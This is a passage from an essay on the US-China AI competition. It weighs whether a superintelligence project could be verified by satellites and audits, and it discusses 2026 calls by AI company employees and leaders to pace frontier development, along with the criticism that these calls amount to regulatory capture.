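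People who favour racing object that China would cheat on an agreement. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when military uses are easy to tell from civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both.

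The investment figures for 2026 make that harder to accept. Five companies are building data centres on an enormous scale for commercial reasons, and a secret superintelligence project could look like another commercial data centre in satellite images. Inspectors would have to know what the chips inside were doing, which could expose military or commercial secrets. The paper itself warns that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. It also proposes whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, and these now seem more important than satellites.

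The main disagreement is still over how likely a decisive advantage is, and the five tests can't settle it. They are based on rivals, weapons, budgets and responses, all of which leave evidence before a war. A technology whose military value arrives all at once might leave little evidence until it was too late to respond. That possibility is a good reason to worry about frontier models even if "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition, but it isn't evidence that such a sudden gain will happen.

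### Calls to slow down

Some of the people building the models want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed a law that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

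These calls fit the trust dilemma quite well. People who would hold back if everyone did, but not alone, are likely to ask for rules that bind their competitors. The signatories also focused on the part of the work that Katzke and Futerman fear most, using AI to speed up AI development.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a less flattering explanation when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that leading companies would shape the rules in their own favour. Rules could favour them by burdening small competitors more than large ones, and it is hard to tell a sincere request from a self-serving one when both ask for the same law. The employees who signed the letter have less obvious reason to want such rules, though many probably own shares in their companies.

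The calls are better evidence that competitive pressure exists than of which rival causes it. An American law would bind most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's nearest competitors, but not DeepSeek. If Chinese developers were only two months behind, they could take the lead during a 90-day wait that only American companies observed, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort.
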